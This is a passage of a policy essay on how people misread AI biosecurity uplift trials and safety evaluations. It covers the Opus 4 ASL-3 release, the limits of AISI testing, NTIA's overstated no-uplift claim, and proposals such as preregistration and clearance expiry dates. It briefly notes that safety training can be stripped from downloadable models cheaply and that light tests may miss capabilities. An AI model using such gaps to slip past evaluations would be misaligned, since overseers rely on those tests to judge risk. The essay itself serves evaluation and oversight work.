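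A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on biology problems at a computer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the laboratory trial's, so AI probably helped more at the computer than at the bench, though the studies measured different things. Someone who knew only that this result was significant and the laboratory trial's wasn't couldn't have drawn that conclusion, because a small trial and a large one can differ in significance even when they estimate the same effect.

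### How informed readers responded

Before seeing the results of the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat (METR, 2026). A modest reduction seems about right for evidence this imprecise.

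Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range after the forecasters learned the trial's result. But they also learned each other's forecasts, so some may have moved toward the group rather than responded to the data. An official who takes their agreement as a sign that the trial's evidence was strong could be overestimating that evidence.

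The same forecasters expected that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Uplift on a laboratory task is different from an increase in risk, because an attacker who is five times as likely to finish the laboratory work still has to complete the other steps of an attack. Anyone who reports "five times" in a briefing therefore has to specify what increased fivefold.

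### A warning taken for an arrival

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. It had not determined that the model had one. Readers can easily miss that distinction even when a journalist reports it correctly.

Perrigo opened a *TIME* exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, with the news that the latest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. Further down, Perrigo explained that Anthropic wasn't certain of this and quoted its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo also reported that Anthropic might relax the safeguards if more testing showed the model didn't need them.

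Someone who skimmed the article could still conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The headline has the model "triggering" safeguards, which suggests it did something to set them off. The article describes ASL-3 as appropriate for a system that could substantially help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons, so a reader may assume any model under ASL-3 could give that help. Kaplan also told Perrigo that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models in Anthropic's uplift trials. Perrigo didn't mention that the measured uplift, 2.53 times, was under the limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk.

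Hindustan Times accurately reported that, in the same period, the companies "could no longer rule out" that their models would help people with little scientific background. It then asked whether the world was on the brink of a "nightmarish age" of AI-enabled bioterrorism. Both sentences are defensible, but readers are more likely to remember the question about bioterrorism.

Specialists can make this mistake too. In 2024, a critic accused Anthropic of quietly changing a red line, but the critic had mistaken a score that Anthropic was treating as a warning for the danger level.

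An official who believes the danger has arrived may press for lasting restrictions that the evidence can't yet justify. She is also likely to misjudge later events. If Anthropic had gathered better evidence and moved Opus 4 to the lower standard, she might have thought the company reckless. A year without an attack would have been weak evidence either way, because it could mean that nobody capable of an attack had tried one.

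### Tested, but not approved

When a developer announces that a government institute tested its model before release, people may think the government approved it. The UK AI Security Institute has declined that role. After about a year of testing, it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe.

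It gave three reasons for caution. AISI had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out nearly everything a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. In expert probing, it usually tested each scenario only once. A model's performance also varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one didn't show how much help the model could give in another.

The amount of testing varied as well. AISI was piloting three levels of effort:

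| Level | What testers do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly human uplift trials | Several weeks |

AISI moves to a higher level of testing only if lighter, quicker tests produce something concerning or surprising. A report that AISI tested a model and found nothing alarming could therefore describe weeks of work by experts, or a few days of automated questions that gave no reason to go further. AISI considered the light tests to have low accuracy, and it didn't yet know how often they would miss something that heavier tests would catch.

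AISI still sees good reasons to test, because its staff can check companies' claims and developers can strengthen their safeguards against the attacks its testers find. But a developer may receive such feedback and release the model anyway, so an announcement that AISI took part doesn't show what AISI thought of the result.

Decision-makers can also misread METR's reviews. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. A minister who hears this might wrongly conclude that METR vouches for Anthropic's safeguards, but METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could also mislead people, because a developer can follow all the required procedures and still release a dangerous model.

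### A clearance for an earlier system

A US government report shows how decision-makers can extend a conclusion to systems no one has tested. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, examines the risks and benefits of letting anyone download a model. In the *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with what people can find on the internet.

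NTIA cites no experiment for that sentence. In the notes around it, the agency repeatedly cites RAND's exercise, which tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023. RAND's teams used the chatbots with their safeguards on, and one chatbot refused many detailed questions. Mouton and colleagues said they hadn't examined fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. But people who download a model can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. NTIA itself notes that researchers had stripped the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

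NTIA was more careful elsewhere in the chapter. It warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all the relevant models, and said it was unclear how open models compared with other sources of information. If that was unclear, NTIA couldn't know that no model offered uplift. It could more defensibly have written that one small study of two chatbots had found no significant advantage in planning.

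RAND has since published a very different assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024, including one that anyone can download. They concluded that the models could already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon, and warned that flawed assessments may create a "false sense of security". They did not compare people who had a model with people who had only the internet, so their study doesn't measure uplift either. But anyone who still cites RAND as finding no increase in risk is relying on a study of 2023 models and has to explain why it applies to later ones.

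The laboratory trial can be misused in the same way. In 2026, Hindustan Times took it to suggest that models "still have some way to go" as laboratory assistants. The participants had used models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the older models often gave participants wrong advice, and that models from 2026 do better. If wrong advice was one reason so few people succeeded, a repeat with current models could turn out differently, though a beginner with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will get better at using AI and developers will build easier tools around it.

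### Naming the decision first

If OpenAI had decided beforehand that a significant rise in total accuracy would lead to a larger study, nobody would have needed to argue about the correction afterward. AISI similarly aims to define in advance which results it would count as above a threshold. METR's account of the laboratory trial separates the question of when a company needs to start building safeguards from the question of when those safeguards must be working reliably. An early-warning result can answer the first question, but a company that wants to operate without the safeguards in the meantime needs a rule-out.

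Preregistration, or filing the plan and the main measure before collecting data, helps with part of this. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three tasks as their main outcome, so they couldn't lead with the one significant result they found among regular attenders. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI institutes to host a secure registry, so that outsiders can review the plan for a sensitive study without the plan becoming public. They also recommend reporting results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. Following that recommendation would have moved OpenAI's footnote into the main text.

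The trial's registered plan specified what the researchers would measure, but not what a company or government should do about a risk ratio of 0.79 or 3. Readers could at least compare the result with predictions made before it was known, and see that it was lower than specialists had expected.

Naming the decision a test will inform can also improve the test. In the network example, the developer gave its model one attempt at each network and sent the same score to two officials. If the testers had known that one official would use the score to decide whether the weights should be published, they would have had good reason to allow as many attempts as a person with a downloaded copy could make.

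### Stating what a clean result permits

A report on a clean result could state which decisions the result supports and which it doesn't. The report on the laboratory trial, for example, could have stated that fivefold uplift was unlikely for beginners who had eight weeks and mid-2025 models. It could also have stated that the result didn't justify removing safeguards from a later model and had no bearing on trained biologists.

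RAND's experience suggests that such statements help only if people see them. Mouton and colleagues wrote on page 17 that their results couldn't disprove the existence of risk, but the finding of no significant difference was in a box on page 1. A better box would have given the range of effects the study couldn't exclude, next to the average.

A careless reader could report the upper limit of an interval as a finding that AI makes beginners 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Reporting both ends of the interval makes this harder. "Between a quarter as likely and 2.6 times as likely" is clumsy, but few people would mistake it for proof of either safety or danger.

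### Expiry dates

A clean result could also come with an expiry date. METR's account proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. That interval is sensible for a fast-moving subject, but a six-month expiry would have made the laboratory trial nearly useless, because participants finished on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, four days short of six months later.

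The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to the METR account, finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, and later studies should go faster. Adding another model is also fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

Retesting after specific events may work better than retesting on a fixed schedule. AISI suggests testing again when a developer gives a model new tools, fine-tunes it for a specialized field or lets it handle longer inputs, and when outsiders find new ways to bring out its abilities. If a clearance lapsed after any of these events, that would cover most of the changes that make old results misleading. However, a developer controls only some of these events, and it may not hear for months that someone else has built a better tool.

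Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit a statistical formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap question sets. Researchers would then run a new trial only when the predicted uplift was worrying. This would make expiry dates much cheaper to enforce. There are currently too few large trials to fit such a formula reliably, and in the laboratory trial, models with excellent scores on biology questions gave beginners less measurable help than specialists had predicted.

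When a clearance expires, the capability returns to "not ruled out". Expiry isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, and a developer that had kept basic safeguards in place might only need to test again. METR limits its six-month proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, since the company can tighten the safeguards on its own servers if the next trial goes badly. An expiry date wouldn't have helped the official who cleared the weights in the network example, because people who had downloaded them could keep using them after that date.
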